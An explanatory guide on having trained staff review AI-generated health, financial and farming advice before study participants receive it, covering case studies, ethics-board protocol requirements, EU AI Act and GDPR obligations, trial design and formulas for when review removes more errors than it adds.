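# Human review of AI recommendations in research that affects participants' money, health or livelihood

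## Why staff check AI advice before study participants receive it

Some studies give participants advice written by an AI system. The advice may concern what a symptom means, how much to borrow or which pesticide to spray, and a mistake can lose someone money, harm their health or ruin their harvest. Many study teams therefore have trained staff check the advice first.

Here, a participant is a person enrolled in a study who receives the AI's advice or is affected by it. A recommendation is any AI output about what a participant should do or what is probably true of their case. A reviewer is a trained staff member who may approve, change, hold back or replace a recommendation. People outside research often call such review "human in the loop". *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, from the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, defines the term as people guiding, validating, improving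 or overriding an AI's output before anyone acts on it.

Staff can check AI advice before, during or after its delivery. In review before release, participants receive only recommendations that a reviewer has approved. In live supervision, a reviewer watches the AI talk with the participant and can stop the conversation. In review after delivery, staff read recommendations that participants already have and correct any errors, which helps only if the correction arrives before the error causes harm.

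### What a wrong recommendation costs

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adult patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, in the days before an urgent care appointment. The chatbot asked about their complaint and then suggested possible diagnoses. If a system like this tells someone with a dangerous condition to wait, it may be too late for treatment to work by the time anyone corrects the advice. Chatbots have made this mistake in a trial that used written scenarios rather than people who were ill. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) reports that two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was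 told to lie down in a dark room.

*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), which tests language models on numerical questions about credit card agreements, argues that personal finance is at least as high-stakes as other finance because it affects many more people. Bad AI advice about borrowing usually does its harm gradually, as a participant who borrows too much or misunderstands a rate pays for the mistake every month. A study can undo this loss most easily, since a team that notices early can warn the participant and refund the interest. A default is harder to undo because it can stay on a credit record for years.

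*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pest adviser for small farms in Ghana that sends its recommendations to local extension officers, the civil servants who advise farmers, for checking before the farmer sees them. The wrong product or dose can ruin a crop or poison the person spraying it. A study can reimburse the farmer for the wasted chemical, but the farmer can't repeat the growing season. There may also be very little time to catch a mistake. The ethics statement of *KrishokTech* (2026), a Bengali-language farm adviser, warns that farmers may act immediately on fluent but wrong chemical advice, especially where they can't easily reach an officer.

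In each of these cases the participant follows wrong advice, which is an error of commission. In an error of omission, the advice fails to mention a danger. Omissions are harder to catch because every sentence the reviewer reads may be true.

The Ghanaian officers seem to have spent much of their effort adding missing information. They reviewed 135 reports during training sessions, left 102 as they were, reworded 14 without changing the substance, and changed the substance of 19. In 16 of those 19 they revised the choice or dose of pesticide, for example by adding regional brand names or an exact dilution. In nine they strengthened the safety advice, such as warnings about protective clothing or keeping the chemical away from water. The other 116 reports are weaker evidence of good advice than they seem, because Li and colleagues used the officers' decisions to define which recommendations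 were correct, so any mistake an officer missed counted as good advice.

No reviewer can catch every omission. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses lacked the patient's final diagnosis in ten of the 98 cases that Brodeur and colleagues analysed. The doctors who settled on those final diagnoses had eight weeks of later notes and test results, which were not available to anyone watching the original chat.

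### The reasons for review

Unlike someone who chooses to ask a chatbot about a rash at home, a study participant gets AI advice because researchers recruited them, picked the model, wrote its instructions and perhaps paid them to take part (the Boston patients got 25 dollars, later 50). This gives the study team legal and ethical duties, which the study protocol has to meet. Participants may well also assume that a clinic or university has vetted whatever it sends out.

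Participants often can't check AI advice themselves. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

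Some of that gap came from what people typed. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. People were also bad at picking out the correct suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of the conditions users wrote down at the end. The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well behind current ones. A better model would make fewer wrong suggestions, but it wouldn't obviously make people better at spotting those that remain.

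Financial decisions allow a cleaner test because researchers can design a choice with a right answer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, so nobody had a good reason to pick the worse one. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of optimal choices by over 20 percentage points, while promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome did not weaken its influence.

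The people least able to judge advice may also get worse advice. *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a study of what language models tell people about their finances, concludes that what users ask will probably limit the quality of the answers even as the models improve. According to a summary by Stanford's business school, De Silva's team found that people with low financial literacy wrote prompts that conveyed less about their situation, and that following the resulting advice left simulated users nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60. Because the users were simulated, the dollar figure is less reliable than the direction of the effect.

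Staff can also check AI advice against local facts that the model doesn't have. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, uses machine learning to help decide where to work. According to *GiveDirectly's approach to responsible AI/ML* (Lummis, Luk and Ramprasad, 2024), staff first visit the area and ask local government and other informants whether the model's picture makes sense. IDinsight's *Applying AI to improve your program?* describes rural health workers in Bangladesh who gave nutrition advice and learned that they had to win over husbands or mothers-in-law, depending on who held power in the household. Users wouldn't enter that information into a symptom checker. This is a reason to choose reviewers who know the community, because a specialist in the capital who has never seen the village may also lack this information.

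Finally, a fault in a model can reach everyone who asks a similar question, whereas a bad human adviser misleads only their own clients. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) reports that Farmer.Chat, an AI farm adviser, has served over 1.5 million queries across four countries. If one answer in a thousand contained a dangerous dose, there would be about 1,500 such answers. A reviewer who spots the first few can get the fault fixed before it reaches more people.

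Review can also spread a mistake. The Ghanaian system stores recommendations that officers have approved and reuses them when a new case closely matches an old one. In a simulation, it used stored recommendations for 739 of 1,240 cases. If an officer approves a wrong dose, the system can repeat it in every closely matching case until someone notices.

### The case against

Review before release takes time, and speed is much of the reason for using an AI adviser. Farmers in Ghana already wait too long for extension officers, and Li and colleagues describe crop damage mounting while they do. Requiring the same officers to check the AI's advice could bring that delay back. Review delays every recommendation, including the correct ones, so it can take more time than it saves, although the Humanitarian Leadership Academy tells its readers that checking always takes less time than acting on a flawed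 finding would waste. For a participant who needs an ambulance, the delay may be the most dangerous part of the process.

Review also takes a lot of staff time. In the Boston study, a board-certified physician watched each of the 100 chats over a video call, ready to interrupt, and then went through any errors with the patient. No physician had to stop a chat. They made remarks to patients on three occasions, and only one of those corrected the AI, which had placed a past operation in the future. The result can't settle whether the physicians' time was well spent, because zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be alarming in a clinic that sees thousands of people.

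In farming, there may be nobody to check the AI's advice. According to IDinsight, sub-Saharan Africa has between 1,800 and 10,000 farmers per extension worker, while the United Nations guideline is 800. The shortage of advisers that makes an AI adviser attractive also leaves few people to review its advice. Matching staff to the volume of advice is a separate problem.

Software can do some of the checking. The automated verifier in *KrishokTech* caught 114 of the 118 dosage errors that its developers inserted as a test. That is a good result, and any human reviewer should have to beat it or at least catch different errors. But even four missed errors are too many if farmers spray the wrong doses.

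The most serious objection to review is that reviewers can make good advice worse. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If reviewers fix 15 of those but wrongly change 2% of the 980 good ones, they remove 15 mistakes and add about 20. As the AI improves, review becomes more likely to add mistakes overall, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct advice to spoil.

There is some evidence that adding an expert to a capable AI system can lower its accuracy. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI help read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. In another study they cite, physicians with a language model did only slightly better than physicians without one, and the model alone did better than both groups. Neither study tested review directly, since the doctors were using the AI to help with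 their own diagnoses rather than approving finished advice.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and approve nearly everything. University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* argues that staff who must approve hundreds of low-risk recommendations soon treat approval as routine, so an institution could "add considerable work and gain very little protection". The post relies on a made-up example of a student support service and offers no data. Its claim is somewhat plausible because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. The post argues only against reviewing everything, so staff could still review the recommendations where a mistake would do the most harm.

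### Unreviewed advice for business owners in Kenya

The best evidence of what happens to participants when nobody checks AI advice comes from a field experiment in Kenya, first reported in the working paper *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, the researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small businesses such as fast-food stalls and poultry farms. Most had little money to lose, with monthly profits ranging from about 2,650 Kenyan shillings near the bottom of the sample to over 55,000 near the top, or very roughly $15 to $340.

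The researchers randomly gave 322 of the owners an AI business adviser, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 owners got links to business training guides, which almost nobody seems to have used, so they serve as a placebo group. Owners reported their sales and profits in three surveys before the adviser became available and four afterwards, and the researchers combined those figures into a single performance index.

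On average the adviser made no detectable difference. The average hid a split, which the team had planned in advance to look for. In the final version, published in the journal *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been below the median at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the AI. Those above the median "may have benefited by over 15%". The wording is careful for a reason. After correction for multiple tests, the online appendix by Otis and colleagues gives a p-value of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, so the harm to weaker businesses is the firmer of the two findings. (The working paper had put the loss at about 8%.)

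Weaker and stronger owners acted on different suggestions from the AI, although they asked similar questions, asked about as many, and got similar answers. When Otis and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from the answers which kind of owner had received them, it did no better than guessing. The average owner got about two dozen suggestions. Weaker owners leaned towards generic ones, such as cutting prices and buying advertising, which lose money if they don't bring in enough new customers. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their own business. One rented out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a way to get power during blackouts.

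This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the main result. It comes from an exploratory analysis of owners' short descriptions of changes to their businesses. Among weaker owners in the placebo group, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising. The AI raised that share by 11.8 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 23, so the true effect could be tiny.

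Nobody appears to have checked GPT-4's advice before business owners received it. Otis and colleagues connected the model directly to WhatsApp, told owners that no human was writing the replies, and describe no step at which a person read them first. They did warn owners that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful and urged them to think carefully about what to follow. Weaker businesses still lost money. No group went without the warning, so it may have prevented bigger losses, but it didn't prevent them all. An ethics board had approved the study, and the researchers write that the negative results "gave us pause". They defend the experiment by saying that nobody knew beforehand which group would do better.

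The experiment shows that unreviewed advice can hurt the participants least able to absorb a loss, and that a team watching only the average would never find out. It doesn't show that review would have helped, because no group had its advice reviewed. A reviewer looking for errors would probably have approved nearly all the replies, because advice like "offer a discount" isn't false. It is reasonable for one shop and ruinous for another, and both shops were getting much the same messages.

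To prevent the losses, a reviewer would have needed to know each owner's margins and customers, and to tell them which of the two dozen ideas not to use. That is closer to a business mentor's job. It might have been affordable here, since the owners sent only 4,810 messages during the experiment. A reviewer who instead removed every discount could have also deprived the stronger owners of good ideas.

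In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a later article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers call escalation to human support (passing a case to someone with more expertise) "a critical safeguard" for high-stakes decisions. They also suggest checklists and warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins. These suggestions are sensible, but their experiment didn't test any of them.

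Two related trials appear in a public registry. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* compares entrepreneurs in Kampala who get a customised language model with a control group. It should help to show whether the Kenyan pattern holds elsewhere, but it will provide little evidence about reviewers. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* comes closer to the missing comparison because it gives about 4,000 jobseekers guidance from a person, an AI or both together, with employment among the main outcomes. But a counsellor who works alongside an AI is doing a different job from a reviewer who can stop its advice from reaching participants.

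## Writing the review into the study protocol

A team that wants staff to check its AI's advice has to describe that review in the study protocol, the document that sets out what the researchers will do and to whom. The ethics board that must approve research on people, called an institutional review board (IRB) at American universities, uses the protocol to decide whether the study may start. A protocol that promises only "a human in the loop" gives the board very little to judge, since the phrase could mean a doctor who reads every message or an intern who skims a sample each week.

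### What an ethics board needs to know

The board has to know what the AI produces. Huang, a radiology researcher who reviews AI studies for Emory University's board, tells applicants in the slides *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (2026) to name the model, its provider and its version. Applicants should also state whether the system will change during the study, and Huang distinguishes between a new prompt, retrained weights and continuous learning. Such changes matter because the people checking the AI's recommendations get used to how a system behaves, and an updated model may make mistakes they haven't learned to look for. According to the University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies*, a team must get the board's approval before it changes how a study uses AI.

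A protocol should state the reviewers' qualifications, the longest time a recommendation can wait for review, and what the participant gets if nobody reviews it in time. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), from a research policy centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, advises boards to look for a procedure by which professionals review outputs promptly, before those outputs influence a participant's care. If the software sends an unreviewed recommendation after 24 hours, the study doesn't have review before release, even if the protocol says it does.

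The protocol should also assign the power to hold back a single message and the larger power to switch off the AI for everybody. The MRCT Center wants boards to see criteria for intervening. The protocol should also state that a reviewer may pause the system without asking permission, because a junior employee may otherwise hesitate to halt a trial that a professor spent years getting funded.

Michigan asks for procedures for managing errors. At a minimum, these should cover who contacts the participant and how soon, and who pays for any loss. The team should also search earlier messages for the same fault. US regulations already require prompt reports to the board about unexpected problems that put participants at risk.

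The University of Washington wants the consent form to explain the AI's role, whether the system learns during the study and, where relevant, whether a person will review its outputs before they influence decisions. Michigan adds that the form should mention that the AI's output may be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The MRCT Center wants researchers to check that participants have understood.

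The wording takes some care. "Experts check all our advice" may well lead participants to stop checking it themselves. For a study in which staff read everything, the form could put it like this:

> A computer program (an AI) writes the advice in this study. A trained member of our staff reads each message before you get it, and may change it or hold it back. This can take up to one working day. Our staff sometimes miss mistakes. You do not have to follow the advice. If a message looks wrong to you, or you have acted on one and are worried, call the number below. In an emergency, do not wait for us.

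A warning like this doesn't replace review. The Kenyan business owners got one, and it didn't prevent all the losses.

### Which of this guidance binds anyone

In the United States, the binding federal regulation on research with people is the Common Rule, which covers studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. It doesn't mention AI, but it requires researchers to minimise risks, and any remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits.

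Washington's guidance is compulsory for the studies it covers. Since 29 August 2025, applicants have had to submit an extra form on AI if a School of Medicine researcher leads the study and it recruits the university's patients or uses its medical data. The guidance does not cover an economist on the same campus who tests a borrowing chatbot on shopkeepers. The full board is more likely to review studies that use a tested AI system in ways that could affect patients' care than early development work. Michigan's guidance applies more broadly but is less strict. It describes what the boards expect, although every applicant has had to answer the new AI questions in the application form since May 2026.

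The other documents are not binding by themselves. The MRCT Center's framework is a voluntary tool, and Huang's slides carry a disclaimer that they are not official Emory policy. The slides are still a good guide to what an AI specialist will ask. Huang expects a specialist to look at any chatbot that gives participants unscripted health advice.

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) advises the US health secretary but can't issue rules. Teachers College, Columbia University has published ten of the committee's questions about AI research, with the college's own answers for researchers. The questions deal mainly with data, consent and when a project counts as research, and none covers who checks an AI's output before a participant acts on it.

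Where these documents agree, they do so partly because they have common origins. Washington drew its approach largely from the MRCT Center's framework and a white paper by Tamiko Eto, who also sat on the framework's task force. Eto's *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool* (2025) lists automation bias among the risks for boards to raise, and reports that the tool made board reviewers 21% more confident. It would be more useful to know whether they spotted more problems. None of the guidance specifies how many errors a study's reviewers should catch, so a team has to propose a figure and defend it.

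### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires providers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them in use. Providers are the organisations that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. The current text of this requirement is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to keep in mind that people easily come to trust such a system without checking it, or more than it deserves, which the Act calls automation bias.

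Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make human oversight possible, but it doesn't require anyone to read each recommendation before release. Only some biometric identification systems need two people to confirm a result. A provider could arguably meet the clause on automation bias with a page in the manual, which would do little to help a reviewer with 200 messages left at the end of the day. Article 26 separately requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

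Many advice studies don't involve a high-risk system. The Act's high-risk category includes AI that scores people's creditworthiness, decides on public benefits or triages emergency patients (Annex III), as well as many medical devices (Annex I). A symptom checker could easily count as a medical device. A pest adviser almost certainly isn't high-risk, and a chatbot that explains loans without scoring the borrower probably isn't either.

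The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. That exemption fits an adviser that the team builds for the trial and will switch off when it ends, but it is a weak defence for a tool that a health ministry hopes to adopt afterwards. An off-the-shelf commercial chatbot doesn't obviously qualify, because under a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, any other AI system used in research remains subject to the Act.

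A second exemption covers research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not real-world testing. The Act's definition of real-world testing refers to checking whether the system conforms to the Act, so an academic team might argue that its trial falls outside the definition. A team that relies on this argument should get it in writing from a lawyer.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* sets the conditions for testing high-risk AI systems in the real world. The provider submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which has 30 days to answer. In most countries, the plan is approved if the authority doesn't answer in time. Testing can last six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. These conditions don't replace ethical review. Article 60 also requires suitably qualified people with the necessary training and authority to oversee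 the testing, and people must be able to effectively reverse and disregard the AI's predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under *Article 61*, participants must be told before they consent how to request that an AI output be reversed or disregarded.

Unlike a lender's refusal, advice often can't be reversed once a participant has acted on it, for example by spraying a field. Where participants are likely to act at once, reviewing the advice before they receive it may be the only realistic way to meet the condition.

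In July 2026, the EU postponed the oversight duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation also opened Article 60 to products such as medical devices and softened the duty to train staff. It did not delay the transparency duties for AI that talks directly to people, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

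| Duty | Applies from | What it means for a study |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, reworded July 2026 | Train reviewers, with no guaranteed level of knowledge |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Say so in the chat as well as on the consent form |
| Real-world testing (Article 60) | 2 August 2026 | Approved plan, consent, qualified oversight, reversible outputs |
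| Human oversight of Annex III systems (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 | Credit scoring, emergency triage, public benefits |
| Human oversight of Annex I systems (Article 14) | 2 August 2028 | Many medical devices |

Article 60's conditions for testing a high-risk system took effect before the general duty to design such systems so that people can oversee them. But the EU also postponed most of the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a team could try to argue that Article 60 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Relying on that argument for a trial would be unwise, particularly as an ethics board would want most of the conditions met anyway.

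### Automated decisions under the GDPR

A study not covered by the AI Act still has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one exception, but a person who has consented can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The conditions for the exceptions are stricter when the decision uses health data.

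Advice that a participant is free to ignore probably isn't a decision in this sense. The article is more likely to matter when the same software also decides something, such as who gets a loan or which patients a nurse calls back.

Adding a reviewer takes the decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's output without influencing it doesn't count. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. On that reasoning, a reviewer who approves practically everything may give a study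 little legal protection.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are approving recommendations without checking them, because the AI may be right most of the time. The protocol should require other evidence, such as records of what reviewers looked at and changed. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, so teams should check which text is in force.

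### What a trial of reviewed advice measures

Review protects participants, but it also changes what a trial measures. If staff correct the AI's advice before anyone receives it, the results reflect the AI and its reviewers together. Those results may not hold if a government or company later uses the tool without the reviewers, or with busier ones.

In an invented trial, 1,800 market traders are thinking of taking out a loan. The researchers randomly assign 600 to get no advice, 600 to get an AI's advice directly, and 600 to get the same AI's advice after a debt counsellor has approved or changed it. Six months later, 120 traders in the no-advice group (20%) have missed a repayment, compared with 108 in the unreviewed-advice group (18%) and 84 in the reviewed-advice group (14%).

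Reviewed advice cut missed repayments by six percentage points and unreviewed advice by about two, so the counsellors' review accounted for about four. A trial without the unreviewed group would have found only the six-point reduction, and a bank that then launched the chatbot without counsellors would wrongly expect the same benefit.

That split is less certain than the total. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point benefit runs from about 2 to 10, while the interval for the counsellors' four points runs from about 0 to 8. The trial would need roughly 1,300 people in each of the reviewed and unreviewed groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference between them. That requirement will probably limit many teams to the comparison with no advice, but they can still say plainly that they tested the AI's advice and the human review as a package.

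Even a large trial wouldn't show that the counsellors helped by catching errors. Reviewed advice arrives later, which might give a trader time to reconsider the loan. People may also trust advice more if they know a person has read it. The researchers can reduce this second problem by telling everyone who gets advice that a counsellor checks it for only some participants, without saying which.

The groups also have to stay separate. If both AI groups used a system that recycles approved recommendations, as the Ghanaian pest adviser does, the "unreviewed" traders would get advice that counsellors had already corrected. If a counsellor discovers a dangerous fault that must also be affecting the unreviewed group, the team can't leave it uncorrected to keep the comparison clean. The protocol should commit the team to fixing such faults in both groups and recording the date, so that the analysis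 can account for the change.

### When an unreviewed group would be unethical

US rules bar researchers from exposing participants to unnecessary risk, so it matters whether anyone needs to know how the tool performs without reviewers. If a ministry plans to release the tool without them, testing it that way on a few hundred people may prevent harm to many thousands. If everyone agrees that the tool will always have reviewers, participants in an unreviewed group take a risk to answer a question of no practical use.

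Even when the research question is useful, it would be wrong to leave advice unreviewed if a single plausible error could kill or ruin someone before the team could correct it, as with advice about a sudden severe headache. It would also be wrong if earlier work had shown that reviewers catch serious mistakes the AI regularly makes, or if joining the study meant losing a professional check that participants would otherwise get. The Kenyan researchers' defence of their experiment was fair at the time, but it wouldn't justify repeating the design with struggling businesses today.

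A weaker substitute is to give everyone in the AI group reviewed advice, keep the AI's original drafts, and have independent experts grade both versions without knowing which is which. This shows what the reviewers improved or made worse, but not what would have happened to people who followed the drafts. A team might also leave only low-risk questions unreviewed, but it would then need a way to decide which recommendations need review.

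### What authors have to report

Medical researchers have three checklists for studies of AI. All three ask about the people who handle its outputs.

| Checklist | Used for | What it asks about human handling |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Trial protocols | How outputs will contribute to decisions; what expertise users need; plans for finding and analysing the AI's errors, or the reason for having none |
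| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reports of finished trials | How outputs did contribute to decisions; what expertise users needed; the results of any error analysis |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale studies in clinics | How users were trained and saw the output; who made the final decision and how; how often users agreed with the AI and why they departed from it; errors and harms |

DECIDE-AI is the most useful of these checklists for a study with reviewers, even a large trial, which it wasn't written for. Farming and finance teams can use it too. But agreement is an ambiguous measure, because a reviewer who agrees with the AI 95% of the time could be careful or inattentive. Teams should go beyond the checklists and report the detection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers notice and correct, and the false correction rate, which is the share of correct recommendations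 that they make wrong. Readers can judge how far the Boston clinic study's safety record depended on its physicians only because the study reported how often they stepped in.

### A model protocol paragraph

For the reviewed group in the loan trial, the protocol might read:

> The AI adviser (model, version and prompt in Appendix A) drafts answers to participants' questions about borrowing. No draft reaches a participant until a reviewer approves it. Reviewers are qualified debt counsellors who have completed the study's training. They see the question, the participant's income and debts, and the whole draft, and they may approve, change, replace or hold back any draft. If no reviewer acts within one working day, the system tells the participant that the answer will be late and gives the study's telephone number. Any reviewer may pause the adviser for all participants without asking permission.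 Only the principal investigator may restart it, after consulting the independent safety monitor. If anyone finds that a participant has received a wrong recommendation, a reviewer telephones the participant within 24 hours and the team searches both AI groups for the same fault. The study refunds fees and interest that a participant paid because of the error. The principal investigator reports serious cases to the ethics board by the board's deadline. The system keeps every draft, every final version, the reviewer's name and the time spent. The team will not change the model, the prompt or this procedure without the board's approval, except to remove an immediate danger. The consent form explains that an AI writes the advice, that a counsellor checks it for some participants and not others, and that counsellors can miss mistakes. The team will report the results for reviewed and unreviewed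 advice separately and will not describe the effect of reviewed advice as the effect of the AI alone.

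## Deciding which recommendations are reviewed, and when

A research team should decide before the study opens which AI recommendations need a reviewer, and at what point. For example, an AI farm adviser may suggest a pesticide dose in one message and explain how to keep a sales diary in the next. A wrong dose could poison somebody, but the farmer would lose only a few minutes to bad advice about the diary. If both messages wait in the same queue, reviewers have less time to check the dose.

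### Sorting outputs by the harm they could do

A small group can do the sorting in a few hours, as long as it includes someone who has worked with similar participants.

1. List the kinds of output the AI will produce, such as "pesticide dose" or "whether to see a doctor".
2. For each kind, write down the worst mistake the AI could plausibly make, including a danger it might leave out. Grade the harm as severe (death, lasting injury, the loss of a home or a season's income), moderate (a setback that the participant would get over within months) or minor.
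3. Ask what the study could undo after the participant has acted, and how quickly it would have to do so.
4. Estimate how long the participant can safely wait for the advice, and how soon they will probably act on it once they have it.
5. Ask whether the participant would notice the mistake before it did harm. It is better to try this out on a few people than to guess.

The form of review depends first on how long a participant can safely wait. If they can't wait, the system has to send advice immediately, in wording an expert approved beforehand, and alert a person who can step in. If they can wait and a mistake could do severe or permanent harm, the team should review the advice before release. Live supervision suits the same level of harm when the advice emerges over a long conversation, because waiting for approval of every reply would soon make the conversation unworkable.

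If a recommendation could cause moderate harm, staff can review it after delivery, provided they can reach the participant before the damage becomes permanent. For everything else, reviewing a random sample is enough. A participant's ability to notice mistakes can justify lighter review when the potential harm is minor or moderate, but it shouldn't count for much when the harm is severe. People in the British symptom trial, who had nothing at stake, were poor at identifying the models' correct suggestions.

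Here is the procedure applied to six outputs, two each from health, finance and livelihood.

| Output | Worst plausible mistake | Can the study undo it? | Time | Would the participant notice? | Form of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to do about a sudden, severe headache | Tells someone with a brain bleed to rest | No | Can't wait | No | Pre-approved emergency instruction at once, then a call from a clinician |
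| Whether to change a blood pressure dose | Doubles the dose, and the participant faints and falls | Partly | Can usually wait a day; acts at the next dose | Rarely | Before release |
| How much to borrow | A loan the participant can't repay | Mostly only before signing | Can wait a day or two; may sign within hours of the advice | Rarely | Before release |
| A weekly savings target | Leaves too little for the week's bills | Yes, the following week | Acts over the week | Usually | Random sample after delivery |
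| Which pesticide to use, and how much | Poisoning or a dead crop | No | Can wait some hours; may spray the same day | Rarely | Before release, the same day |
| Whether to cut prices | Weeks of sales at a loss | Partly, by raising prices again | Losses build up over weeks | Often too late | After delivery, within two days |

Some of these judgements depend on who takes part. A savings target that is a nuisance to a salaried clerk could mean missed meals for a family with nothing to spare, so a team working with such families should review the target before release. The price cut would also move up a class for a shop close to failing, because the businesses that lost money in the Kenyan experiment were the weaker ones.

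### When review removes more errors than it adds

Reviewers also change some correct recommendations to wrong ones, so a team should work out whether review helps overall. Let N be the number of recommendations, e the share the AI gets wrong, d the detection rate and f the false correction rate.

The AI produces N·e wrong recommendations. Reviewers miss a share 1−d of them, so N·e·(1−d) still reach participants. The other N·(1−e) recommendations were right, but reviewers spoil a share f of those, which adds N·(1−e)·f. The total is:

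> Errors that reach participants = N·e·(1−d) + N·(1−e)·f

Suppose there are 600 recommendations, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones and change 1% of the right ones to wrong ones. The fractions below are averages over many such batches.

| | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 30 | 6 |
| Errors that reviewers fix | 18 | 3.6 |
| Errors that reviewers add | 5.7 | 5.9 |
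| Errors after review | 17.7 | 8.3 |

The same reviewers, working equally well, cut errors by about two-fifths in one case and raise them by about the same proportion in the other. Review reduces the number of errors only if it fixes more than it adds, which means that:

> e·d > (1−e)·f

Rearranging gives a minimum AI error rate of f/(d+f), below which reviewers add more mistakes than they remove. For these reviewers, that rate is about 1.6%, or about ten wrong recommendations in 600.

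When an AI is very accurate, getting reviewers to leave good advice alone matters more than getting them to catch more errors. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% lowers the break-even error rate only to 1.1%, so review would still do net harm if the AI were wrong 1% of the time. Halving the false correction rate lowers it to 0.8%, so review would do net good at that same error rate.

Sorting the outputs can also make review useful where checking everything would add more errors than it removes. Suppose that five of the six errors in the 1% case fall among 100 questions about doses, and only one among the other 500 recommendations. If reviewers check only the dose questions, they miss two of the five errors and add about one. Including the error they didn't review, about four errors reach participants, compared with six without review and about eight when reviewers check everything.

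A team can measure d and f by giving reviewers recommendations that it already knows are right or wrong. The share of recommendations that reviewers query is a poor substitute, as a pilot in Utah suggests. The state is letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When a physician didn't approve, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

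If both percentages refer to the same renewals, second physicians approved about two-thirds of those that the first had queried. The first physicians may still have been right to query them, since the second had more information. But counting the 9% as AI errors would greatly overestimate e. Patients whose renewals were fine also had to wait for them, and the formula doesn't include that delay.

### Weighting errors by severity

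The formula treats a lethal dose and a needless trip to the clinic as one error each. To correct this, let a be the average harm from the errors that reviewers fix, and b the average harm from the errors they add. Review then reduces total harm if:

> e·d·a > (1−e)·f·b

In the case where the AI is wrong 1% of the time, review raises the number of errors from 6 to 8.3. Suppose the AI's errors are dangerous doses, which the team scores at 10 points of harm each, and the reviewers' own errors are mostly needless advice to see a doctor, at 1 point each. The harm is then 60 points without review and about 30 with it, so review roughly halves the harm even though it increases the number of errors.

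Review can also increase harm even when it reduces errors. When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, review cuts errors from 30 to 17.7. But if the AI's errors are trivial (1 point each) and reviewers who shorten messages sometimes delete a safety warning (4 points each), review raises the total harm from 30 points to about 35.

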